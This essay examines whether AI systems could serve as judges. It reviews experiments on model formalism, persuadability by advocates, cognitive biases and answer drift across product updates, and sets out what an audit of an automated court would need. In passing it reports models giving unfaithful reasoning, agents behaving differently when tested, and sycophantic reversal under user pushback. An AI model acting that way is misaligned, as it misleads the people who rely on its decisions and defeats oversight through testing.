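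In a court, the argument would apply to the clerks, lawyers and judges who can object to an unjust order or refuse to carry it out. They are an unreliable safeguard, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies which depended entirely on people still committed atrocities. Their argument also assumes that companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Public courts face less of this competitive pressure. A country can keep human judges and accept slower decisions, although businesses might take their disputes to faster private tribunals.

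The third premise is true by definition, but it applies to fewer systems than one might expect. A trained lawyer can follow a Catala program one paragraph at a time, so it isn't law that only machines can read. Neither is a statute of a million pages, if a person can check the answer to any particular question. The argument fully applies only to law whose answers nobody can check.

### Relying on things nobody understands

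One reply is that people already rely on many things they don't understand. Few passengers could explain how an aircraft stays up. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, so people can sometimes sensibly use things that even experts don't understand.

But researchers can test a medicine without understanding how it works, by giving it to some patients and not others and counting how many recover. People can tell that an aircraft has failed when it crashes. Legal answers have no equivalent test because, as Markou points out, the legal system itself sets the standard for whether they are right. If no person can tell what the law requires, nobody can count how often the machine gets it wrong.

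Statistics can still show whether a law achieves its purpose. If road deaths halve after machines start setting speed limits, that is good evidence that the limits work, but not that a particular driver broke one. A medicine that helps most patients is a success even if it fails for some, but a court that convicts an innocent driver has wronged her however well the system performs on average.

### What an explanation is worth

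Another reply is that AI could explain each person's duties in plain language. Anna only needs to know that she'll get 300 euros if Ben pays at least 200 euros a month for his room, and she doesn't have to know the whole law on heating grants.

This explanation could be useful to Anna even if nobody can check it, as long as the government has to honour it. Tax authorities in some countries already issue advance rulings that bind the authority if the taxpayer's account of the facts was accurate. If automated explanations were binding in the same way, Anna could safely plan around hers. She would still have no protection against a bad rule, or against a system that gave her neighbour a more favourable explanation.

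An explanation that doesn't bind anyone is much less useful, because it may not describe how the machine reached its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but the experiment shows that a convincing explanation can be false without readers being able to tell from the text.

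Anna could do some checking without understanding the law. She could make sure the system had the right facts. She could also change one fact, such as Ben's rent, and see whether the result changed as the explanation predicted. She would catch some false explanations this way, but she still wouldn't know whether parliament had intended the threshold to be 200 euros.

A second AI could check the first. Suppose two systems each get 1 per cent of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 10,000. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong in about one case in 200. Kolt expects many legal AI agents to rely on the same few underlying models, which would make shared errors likely. Kolt also notes that some AI agents behave differently when they know someone is testing them, so good test results might not carry over to real cases.

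The safest remedy is to limit how complicated each decision can be. Parliament could make a machine's decision binding only if the machine can break it into steps that a trained person can check against the law. At two minutes a step, a decision with 50 steps would take an hour and forty minutes to check, which is reasonable when somebody disputes it. A decision with 50,000 steps would take about ten months of full-time work. The law as a whole could still be far too large for anyone to learn, but lawmakers would have to give up any distinction that made individual decisions too long to check.

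## Whether a machine can apply the law and do justice

Even if people could check every step of a machine's ruling, they would still need a reason to let the machine decide. The usual reason is accuracy:

1. A judge's job is to apply the law correctly.
2. Software applies the law more reliably than human judges do.
3. Whoever does a job most reliably should do it.
4. So software should judge.

This argument appeals most to formalists, who think a court should decide by the legal rule alone, regardless of sympathy or whether the result is fair in the particular case. Legal realists, whose criticism of formalism goes back to the early twentieth century, reply that judges have never worked that way, because experience, policy and a sense of fairness also shape their decisions. Some realists think these influences improve the decisions.

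Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have made the second premise plausible, at least for short written cases, though it would have sounded absurd a few years ago.

### A war-crimes appeal

Their first experiment reused an earlier experiment on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide an appeal from a real war-crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges had 55 minutes and read invented briefs about a single, easily understood point of law.

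Spamann and Klöhn gave each judge one of four versions of a case. The versions differed in whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The earlier ruling had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges focused on precedent and policy and didn't mention what the defendant was like.

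Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same appeal as 31 judges and compared their decisions. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but the defendant's character did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. In some attempts they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in others they told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but it always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

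Posner and Saran see this as a failing in the model. Norton (2025), an American bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that human judges can "depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes". She also quotes their argument that GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it performed like the students, who are presumably worse judges.

That argument is weak. Students could be worse judges overall and still be better at following precedent, just as a new driver may be better at stopping at stop signs than one with thirty years' experience. It is also unclear whether the judges departed from a rule to avoid a bad outcome, because the precedent was weak and, with about eight judges in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The judges did, however, treat two defendants differently on the same point of law because one was more likeable.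 Sympathy has a recognised place in sentencing, but this appeal was not about sentencing, and a defendant who lost it for being unpleasant could not have found that out from the written reasons.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), used a more ordinary question. Klerman and Spamann had 61 federal judges decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. Both parties live in one state, the accident happens in another, and the lawsuit is in a third, so the court has to choose which state's law governs the claim.

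If the court is in Wyoming, it follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, it follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties live. This gives four versions of the case:

| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Correct law |
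|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

In each version, either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, which makes eight combinations. The choice of law affected how much money the plaintiff got because it determined whether damages were capped.

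In *Silicon Formalism* (January 2026), Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 and counted a decision as correct if it matched the last column. GPT-5 was correct every time, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a detailed French account of the paper. The judges were correct in 52 per cent of cases, or about 32 of the 61, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the more sympathetic party.

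Computertrends also reports scores of 100 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 75 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 got 50 per cent, slightly less than the judges. A program that always chose the law of the accident state would also score 50 per cent, because it would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong. So even on this one problem, "AI follows the law better than judges" was true of only some models in 2025. The four highest scores belong to models designed to work through a problem before they answer.

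The case may have been in GPT-5's training data, since Klerman and Spamann published a version of their study in 2021. But it could also have been in GPT-4.1's, so prior exposure alone doesn't explain the perfect scores.

### Were the judges wrong?

Posner and Saran warn against concluding from the judges' score of 52 per cent that they were careless. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, so a decision under it that looks like a mistake may have been a deliberate attempt to avoid a bad result. Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, but some judges also misapplied it.

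The original study contains clues about why. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 version reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, the two researchers add that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the state where the accident happened, as American courts generally did until the 1960s.

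Full compensation for an injured person might be justice prevailing over a harsh rule, or it might be judges ignoring a legislature that had capped damages on purpose. The drift back to the older rule is harder to defend, because the accident state's law is no fairer in general, and it looks like habit or a misreading. In a lecture on the experiments, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner himself said that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors, so some of the 48 per cent was plainly error.

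Wyoming's rule always pointed to the law of the accident state, while South Dakota's standard always pointed to the law of the parties' home state. If judges followed the law more often in Wyoming, the reason could be that they found a rule more binding than a standard or that they preferred the accident state's law, and the design makes these explanations hard to separate. In any case, the difference in how often judges followed the law in the two states was not statistically significant.

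The experiment's conditions also favoured the machine. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research such questions, but here they had 50 minutes and no clerks. A judge who could consult a clerk, or GPT-5, would probably have scored well above 52 per cent. Still, when the facts are agreed and the legal test is settled, the best models seem to apply the test more reliably than a judge working alone.

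### Following the law or being fair

The law often requires a judge to do more than apply it correctly, which is the job described in the first premise. A statute may allow an exception for hardship or require the judge to do what is reasonable. A good judge then has to give weight to both the rule and the circumstances of the person in court.

Katz and Zamir (2026) tested whether models do this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments using short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

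People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although both affected people. The models became somewhat less rigid when the prompt asked them to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do. Those two techniques had failed with GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal, so their effect may depend on the case.

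The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Katz and Zamir think this is generally a virtue, and for the losing side it often would be. But consistency helps only if the answer is right. If a statute has two plausible readings and judges split evenly between them, appeals will soon bring the disagreement to a higher court. If every court uses the same model and it always picks the worse reading, they will all make the same mistake, and the pattern of decisions won't reveal it.

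Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes a similar gap in business dealings. When the other party to a contract is in real hardship, people sometimes waive their rights or share the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. These decisions belong to a party to the contract, and a judge often could not require such generosity. But a model that responds this way would be an odd choice for applying a standard such as "good faith".

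Models can also be swayed by some kinds of sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) changed one detail at a time in otherwise identical scenarios. Compared with people, the models gave less credit for a prestigious occupation but showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of a person's character because somebody has wronged them. This could affect how a model assesses a victim's testimony.

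### Sixteen days

*Bowles v Russell*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2007, is the kind of hard case these experiments study. Keith Bowles, a prisoner in Ohio, wanted to appeal after a federal court refused to overturn his murder conviction. The statute gave him 14 days from the order reopening the time to appeal, but the judge mistakenly gave him 17 in that order, and Bowles filed on the sixteenth day.

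A formalist machine that looked only at the statute would compare 16 days with 14 and dismiss the appeal. But in the 1960s the Supreme Court had excused people who filed late because a judge misled them, so a machine that gave great weight to precedent, as GPT-4o did in the war-crimes appeal, might have let Bowles's appeal proceed. Formalism requires the machine to follow the law but doesn't specify whether the statute or the old rulings should prevail.

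A machine told to be fair would surely hear the appeal. If it behaved like the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments, it would give deadlines little weight in other cases too. A prisoner who filed three years late because his lawyer fell ill also has a sympathetic excuse, but if the court hears him, neither the prosecution nor a victim's family can ever treat a case as finished.

The human judges split five to four. The majority dismissed the appeal, overruled the 1960s cases and noted that Congress could authorise exceptions if it found the result unfair. The other four called it intolerable to treat people this way. They would have made an exception for someone who had relied on the court's own order, which would have helped Bowles and kept the deadline for nearly everyone else.

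That narrow exception seems to balance the deadline against fairness to Bowles, which the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments failed to do, but it was the losing view. Bowles would have done better before the machine told to be fair than he did before the Supreme Court, so judges can't be relied on to bend a rule even when they are able to.

Perhaps someone could instruct a machine to follow the rule unless the result is plainly unjust, and then to make the narrowest exception that avoids the injustice. Existing experiments suggest that instructions alone would only partly achieve this. Posner and Saran's post, which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, calls formalism "deeply embedded" in GPT-4o's architecture. Their experiment can't support that, because they changed only the prompts. In *Silicon Formalism* they suggest two other causes, both of which a developer could change: models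 learn from judicial opinions and textbooks that present judging as pure rule-following, and developers seem to add safeguards that favour the rule of law.

Somebody would then have to decide how unjust a result must be before the machine departs from the rule. Judges now answer that question differently, and higher courts correct some of them, but a software setting would apply to every case in the country at once.

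### Whether words have one meaning that a machine can find

Textualists think a judge should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words, whatever the legislature hoped to achieve and whether or not the judge likes the result. If they are right, the human ability to depart from a law's wording is a fault, and a machine without it might make a better judge.

Kieffaber (2026) argues for automated textualist judging by comparing law to chess, where the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He thinks law had its own Deep Blue moment in 2024, in the insurance case *Snell*. One issue, which turned out not to affect who won, was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal court of appeals, put the question to ChatGPT and wrote a separate opinion asking why judges shouldn't use it to find ordinary meaning.

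The most persuasive textualist argument rests on the premise that ordinary meaning is a fact about how people use words. Language models have learned from far more examples of usage than any judge could read, so they should be better at finding that meaning. On this view, a judge who substitutes a personal sense of fairness for the words legislators voted for also takes power that voters gave to somebody else.

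Kieffaber also has a commercial interest in the answer. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) advertise their own product, Arbitrus, an automated system for private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. They claim that it already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000.

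In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) deny that finding ordinary meaning is a matter of looking up a fact. They argue that a model's answer replaces the judge's decision about what the law is with "the aggregated subjective judgments" of many other people, including their biases, or with a prediction of those judgments. They consider this politically illegitimate because it removes human discretion. In the published abstract, they add that using a model draws attention to how many discretionary decisions it takes to infer an ordinary meaning.

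In the trampoline case, a judge could ask a model whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, what landscaping includes, or whether a homeowner who bought this policy would expect it to cover trampolines. The judge must also choose which model to use and whether to include the rest of the policy in the prompt. Each of these choices can change the answer, and no dictionary or model can make them for the judge.

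Tests of language models support this objection. Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each rephrased 2,000 times, and the answers changed with the phrasing. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and differed from human judgments. The difference from human judgments is more damaging for textualists, since a model that disagrees with ordinary people about a word is a poor guide to the word's ordinary meaning. The makers of Arbitrus agree that language models are bad judges, but say their own system is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories.

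Different models can also disagree almost completely. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems. Each system had to say whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. The systems were advising a client, not deciding a lawsuit. But economists and moral philosophers have argued about this question for decades, and a ministry that bought one of these models for its courts might take a side without noticing.

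A textualist can answer that human judges make the same choices less openly. A judge can try three dictionaries and cite the one that helps. Parliament could name one model and fix the wording of the question before any dispute arises, so that everyone faces the same test. This would reduce favouritism, and it is the best reply to Pruss and Allen. But the test would still be somebody's choice about how to read the law, and consistency doesn't make an answer to a doubtful question correct. Newsom is more cautious than Kieffaber. He took part in a discussion, reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, where the panellists agreed that language models should not have the final word in a legal dispute.

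### An examination for judges in Poland

Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska takes one word, but a court also has to write a judgment. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, such as a company's claim that a city wrongly rejected its bid. Candidates for the Chamber first answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to analyse a case and write a decision.

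Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the 2025 examination. The office that supports the Chamber started the project to find out how much such models could help the Chamber's members. The researchers tuned their system on five past examinations and let it search a collection of legal texts.

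The models got satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice questions, but all of them failed the written part. The weaknesses the researchers list include invented material, wrong citations of legal provisions and poor argument. An earlier study of Brazil's bar examination found the same gap between knowing the law and writing about it.

The researchers also had language models mark the written answers, a common way of testing AI and the source of the paper's title. The models' marks often differed from those of the official examiners. This is worrying for any plan to have one machine check another's judgments, although three failed scripts are a small sample.

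The Polish result is also dated. GPT-4.1, which failed in Poland, got only half of the American accident cases right, while GPT-5 got all of them right, so a newer model might pass the Polish test. Karp and colleagues argue that legal answers must always be correct, not just correct on average. No human judge meets that standard, so it is too strict for comparing machines with people.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

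Even if a newer model wrote an excellent judgment, its stated reasons might not be its real ones, as in Turpin and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment. In his lecture, Posner gave this as one of three obstacles to AI judges. He called another "the paradox of the official story". Models learn from the reasons judges publish, which are not always their real reasons, so a model may reproduce the language of judging without reproducing how judges actually decide.

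Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a more fundamental objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even if software could accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case, the prediction would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. The passenger with the delayed flight would get her 250 euros because of those correlations, not because the airline had failed to take reasonable measures.

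The same complaint applies to human judges. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character strongly affected the judges' decisions, but their reasons didn't mention it. They may have hidden its influence or been unaware of it. Either way, the losing side received an incomplete explanation, which is a reason to check outcomes statistically whether a human or a machine decides.

The remaining obstacle Posner raises is that judges belong to an institution. They answer to higher courts, watch what other courts do and respond to political and social pressure. For a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Many people will share this preference, but it concerns who should have authority rather than who would decide more accurately.

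### What a short written case leaves out

All the experiments above gave the machine the facts, but in real trials the parties often agree about the law and dispute what happened. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks all three core abilities of a judge: the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the capacity to justify the result. GPT-5's performance on the accident case makes the claim about legal skills look too sweeping. The claim about finding facts is much stronger, because none of these experiments tested it.

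Suppose the passenger's airline calls its duty manager as a witness, who says that no replacement flight was available. A judge can ask why the search began two hours late, notice that the manager is answering a different question, and order the airline to produce its booking records. A vignette would state whether the airline searched properly. People are not especially good at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying, so a machine might not need to match a judge's intuition about the witness. It would still have to decide what to ask next and which missing document mattered.

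Deciding a case also requires working out which legal question it raises. In the accident vignette, the decision-maker was told that the question was whose law applied. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, say the core requirements of judging include choosing the right legal framework and separating the binding part of an earlier ruling from remarks made in passing. In a real dispute, lawyers on each side would argue for different answers to these questions, and skilful argument might sway a machine more than it should.

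Models are hardest to test on new questions of law. When passengers first claimed compensation for a long delay, there was no known answer to test against, because the Court of Justice had not yet decided *Sturgeon*. Researchers can count how often a model matches known answers, but to assess a new answer they would have to judge whether it was good, and lawyers would disagree about that, as they do about *Bowles*.

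These gaps weaken the third premise, that whoever does the job most reliably should have it. The evidence covers one part of the job, applying settled law to agreed facts. For that part, a court can get most of the benefit of automation while a judge still makes the decision. A program that compared the sentence with the statutory maximum would have flagged the seven-year term in *Walker* before the judge imposed it, and he could have corrected it himself.

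## What can sway an automated judge and who controls it

A judge who knows the law perfectly can still be a bad judge if a minister can tell her how to decide or if she favours people she likes. Courts therefore have to be independent and impartial as well as accurate. A judge is independent if nobody can dictate her decisions or punish her for them, although a higher court may correct them on appeal. She is impartial if she has no stake in the outcome and decides on the law and the evidence, whoever the parties are.

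A judge can be independent without being impartial, for example if she has a job for life but is biased against airlines. She can also be impartial without being independent, if she is fair-minded but the justice minister can dismiss her at any time.

An automated judge has no salary or career, so nobody can bribe it or threaten to dismiss it. The usual protections for human judges, such as secure pay and tenure, are irrelevant to it. Its independence depends on who can change the software, and its impartiality on whether anything except the law and the evidence affects its decisions.

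Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* that the right to be heard requires a judge whom both sides have some chance of persuading. But a judge who always agrees with the better speaker lets the lawyers' skill determine the outcome.

### When one side argues better

To measure this, Suttle and Lillis took 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, each for one side. The researchers then had 20 model configurations decide the cases, including some that used the same model with more or less time to reason. Each model judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates.

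The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the *n* cases in which they face each other, the judge's persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

This is 0 if they win equally often, 0.25 if one of them wins 75 per cent of the cases, and 0.5 if one always wins.

All 20 judges were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of cases. The facts and the law still mattered, since every judge significantly favoured one side in at least 6 of the 15 cases, regardless of who argued them.

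A low score can mean that a model reaches its own decision, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Two further tests help separate these explanations. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they gave the model only an argument against the decision it had reached when given no arguments.

| Judge | Highest win rate of one advocate over another | Decisions that changed when the order was reversed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
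|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (longer reasoning) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (no reasoning) | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Reversing the order of the arguments changed most of GPT-5 nano's decisions, and the model accepted most one-sided arguments. It looks like the judge least affected by advocacy, but probably only because it couldn't compare two arguments well enough to prefer the better one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet seem to have formed views of their own, but reversing the order still changed about one in six of their decisions, and no party should lose a case because of the order of the arguments.

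Suttle and Lillis also tested whether the judges preferred better legal points or better writing. They set an advocate with a summary of the real case's arguments against the same advocate without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin, so legal content made some difference. Two law graduates who compared the arguments rated GPT-5.1's the most persuasive, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently rated GPT-4o's the weakest, and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are not a very firm standard either.

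The study included no human judges, so it doesn't show that software is easier to persuade than they are. People pay for good lawyers partly because they expect human judges to be persuadable too. The cases were also unusually hard, and a routine claim for 250 euros should leave less room for advocacy. But in a close case, a passenger who writes her own claim would be at a disadvantage against an airline with a better advocate. Suttle and Lillis say that how much of this disadvantage to accept is a political question.

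When Claude Sonnet saw its own earlier decision followed by an argument from a user who disagreed, it changed its mind 55 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when it saw only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. In the same comparison, GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change its mind. If a court's only appeal is to more software, and only the loser addresses it, the appeal could therefore be too easy to win before one model and nearly hopeless before another.

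### Prestigious defendants and wronged claimants

Irrelevant details can also affect a decision when nobody is trying to exploit them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five models on stories, including one in which a student, Lucia, lends a classmate her iPad and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves identically in both versions, so her moral character should get the same score.

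The study compared the models' answers with results from earlier research on people:

| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wrongs Lucia | Moral character 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| The employer accused of discrimination is prestigious | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to about 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to about a year longer |
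| The expert witness comes from Ohio State instead of Yale | Death sentence rated 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The "virtuous victim" effect, which raises Lucia's score, is a problem in a trial where the parties dispute whether anyone did wrong. A judge who thinks a claimant is more honest because she seems to be a victim is partly assuming what she has to prove.

These comparisons are rough. The figures for people come from separate studies with different stories, and some concern jurors. Each model's score is usually an average of only ten answers, and those answers varied widely. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, so an average difference of 0.1 means very little.

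The study also reports that models, unlike people, don't rate a sexual-assault victim lower for having earlier consented to intimacy. But only two models answered both versions of that story, and both gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time, so the scale could have hidden a difference between the versions.

Human judges set a low standard for resisting irrelevant influences. The study cites an experiment in which a throw of loaded dice affected the sentences that legal experts chose.

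### How a product update can change the answer

The answer can also depend on which product a court uses and when. In the trampoline case, ChatGPT's answer to Judge Newsom suggested that the work was landscaping, while Google's Bard called it a matter of opinion. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman put the same question to newer models in March 2025 for *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. All ten answers from GPT-4 were yes or leaned towards yes, and all ten from Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no.

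Google replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published Newsom's opinion. Gemini may give a different answer, and nobody can now check whether Bard's single answer was typical.

Nielsen and colleagues blame part of the problem on the chat window, which displays one answer without showing how much the next might differ. They recommend tools such as ChainForge, which can send several versions of a question to several models many times and save all the answers. Newsom did something similar by hand in a later case, *Deleon*, when he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means and looked for what the answers had in common. Nielsen and colleagues warn that models can agree and still be wrong, but a judge who sees them disagree at least has a reason to be careful.

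A fully automated court has no human judge to notice when the system reaches different decisions on the same case. It could decide each case ten times and follow the majority, but a party who lost by six runs to four would receive the same order as one who lost by ten to none. The court would have to publish the split or send close cases to a person.

### Who can change every decision at once

An advocate can usually influence only one case at a time, but whoever trains, updates or instructs an automated court can change all of its decisions. For example, adding the instruction "treat a storm as extraordinary unless the passenger proves otherwise" would, by the next morning, reverse the burden of proof for every passenger delayed by a storm.

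A government that wanted the same result from human judges would have to persuade, pressure or replace them one by one. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, cites Poland and Israel as countries where governments have tried to reform the courts in ways that critics saw as attacks on judicial power. Those were public political fights, whereas a program's instructions can be changed quietly in an afternoon.

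Central control is sometimes legitimate. Parliament changes thousands of future decisions whenever it amends a statute, but it has the authority to do so, it votes in public, and people can read the result. A ministry official or a software supplier has no such authority, and nobody can object to a hidden instruction. Central software could also protect a court from some kinds of pressure, such as a local mayor phoning the judge to ask for a favour.

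China has gone furthest towards a national system. According to Ferrari and colleagues, it has software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, a national AI model for judges and the public, and regional experiments with "robojudges". *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports that the Shenzhen Intermediate Court's system covers 85 steps of the judicial process and almost all civil and commercial cases.

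Judges in Shenzhen still make the decisions. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court there which found that judges first decided who should win and then asked the model to write supporting reasons. Changing the model's instructions would therefore affect the reasons more than the results. That would change if busy judges began to read the model's draft before deciding.

No public record seems to show who writes the instructions for Shenzhen's system, who can change them, or whether judges are told. Zhang and Xu claim that judges see the consistency of such systems as a threat to their independence. But in the survey they cite, 9 per cent of American judges thought courts should use language models and most were unsure. Those figures don't show what worried the judges.

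The United States has the opposite arrangement, with 94 federal trial districts and, by one estimate that Ferrari and colleagues cite, 15,000 to 17,000 state and municipal courts. They have no common policy on buying AI, and no single office could change all their decisions. That protection is weaker if many courts rely on the same few companies, and the big commercial legal research services now include AI. New York's courts specify which AI products judges may use and forbid them to use AI for the decisions they are ethically obliged to make themselves. But approving a product doesn't give a court control over the product's hidden instructions or next update.

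Brazil's courts are taking a middle way by building their own generative AI systems under rules from the National Council of Justice, so the judiciary keeps more of the control.

### What an audit would have to show

Defenders of automation can reply that all these problems are easier to find in software than in people. An auditor can freeze a program, copy it, and have it decide the same case again with one detail changed. Each configuration in Suttle and Lillis's main experiment decided about 1,200 cases drawn from 15 disputes. A human judge who spent an hour on each case would need more than seven months and would soon remember the disputes.

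This is a strong reply, and these studies support it, because they found faults that would be very hard to measure in a human judge. But it holds only if the court can freeze the program. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished, so they had to run their follow-up tests on its successor. A court that rents a model from a company could likewise lose it in the middle of an appeal.

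A court can avoid this by running its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. But such a model may be a worse judge. The stronger advocate won about 64 to 70 per cent of cases before the large open-weight models in the study, compared with about 60 to 63 per cent before the large closed ones. Newer open-weight models may have closed that gap. The court would still have to update its copy when the law changed, and auditors would then have to test it again.

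A convincing audit would have to establish at least the following:

1. The system that decides real cases is the one the auditors tested, with the same instructions, settings and legal sources.
2. Irrelevant changes, such as reversing the order of the arguments, almost never alter the result.
3. Relevant changes do alter it. A program that always ruled for the airline would be perfectly indifferent to irrelevant details.
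4. A party who makes the same legal points in plainer language wins just as often.
5. Somebody with legal authority approved every change to the system, and the public can see what changed and when.

The auditors should also give some of the same cases to human judges, because a fault in the software is a reason to keep human judges only if they do better.

If 3,000 realistic tests of irrelevant changes produce no altered results, the true rate of altered results is probably below 0.1 per cent, because the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. In a court with 15,000 cases a year, that could still mean 15 people whose result depended on something irrelevant. The models in Suttle and Lillis's study fell far short of this standard, at least in hard cases. Even the most consistent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11 per cent of its decisions when the order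 was reversed.

Thousands of tests could also miss deliberate favouritism. If somebody had altered the system to favour one airline, the auditors would find out only if they happened to test cases involving that airline. They can read written instructions to look for favouritism, but they can't read what a model has learned in training the same way, so they would need to keep checking real decisions for unexpected patterns. The ministry or company that runs the system should not be able to choose or dismiss the auditors.

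## Automating bail and sentencing

A judge who releases a defendant before trial is predicting that he will return to court and stay out of trouble, and within months it is clear whether he did. Sentencing requires the judge to decide what punishment an offender deserves, and nothing that happens during a burglar's three-year sentence will show whether he deserved two years instead.

*Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. But the same fact can make a defendant more likely to reoffend and less to blame. Young people reoffend more, so being 19 usually raises a defendant's risk score, yet many judges treat youth as a reason to punish less.

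Even a bail decision takes more than a prediction. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30 per cent chance of missing court. Jailing them all would prevent about 30 missed hearings, but it would also lock up about 70 people who would have come. Those numbers can be estimated statistically, but somebody still has to decide whether preventing the missed hearings justifies jailing the other 70 people.

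### How much human judges disagree

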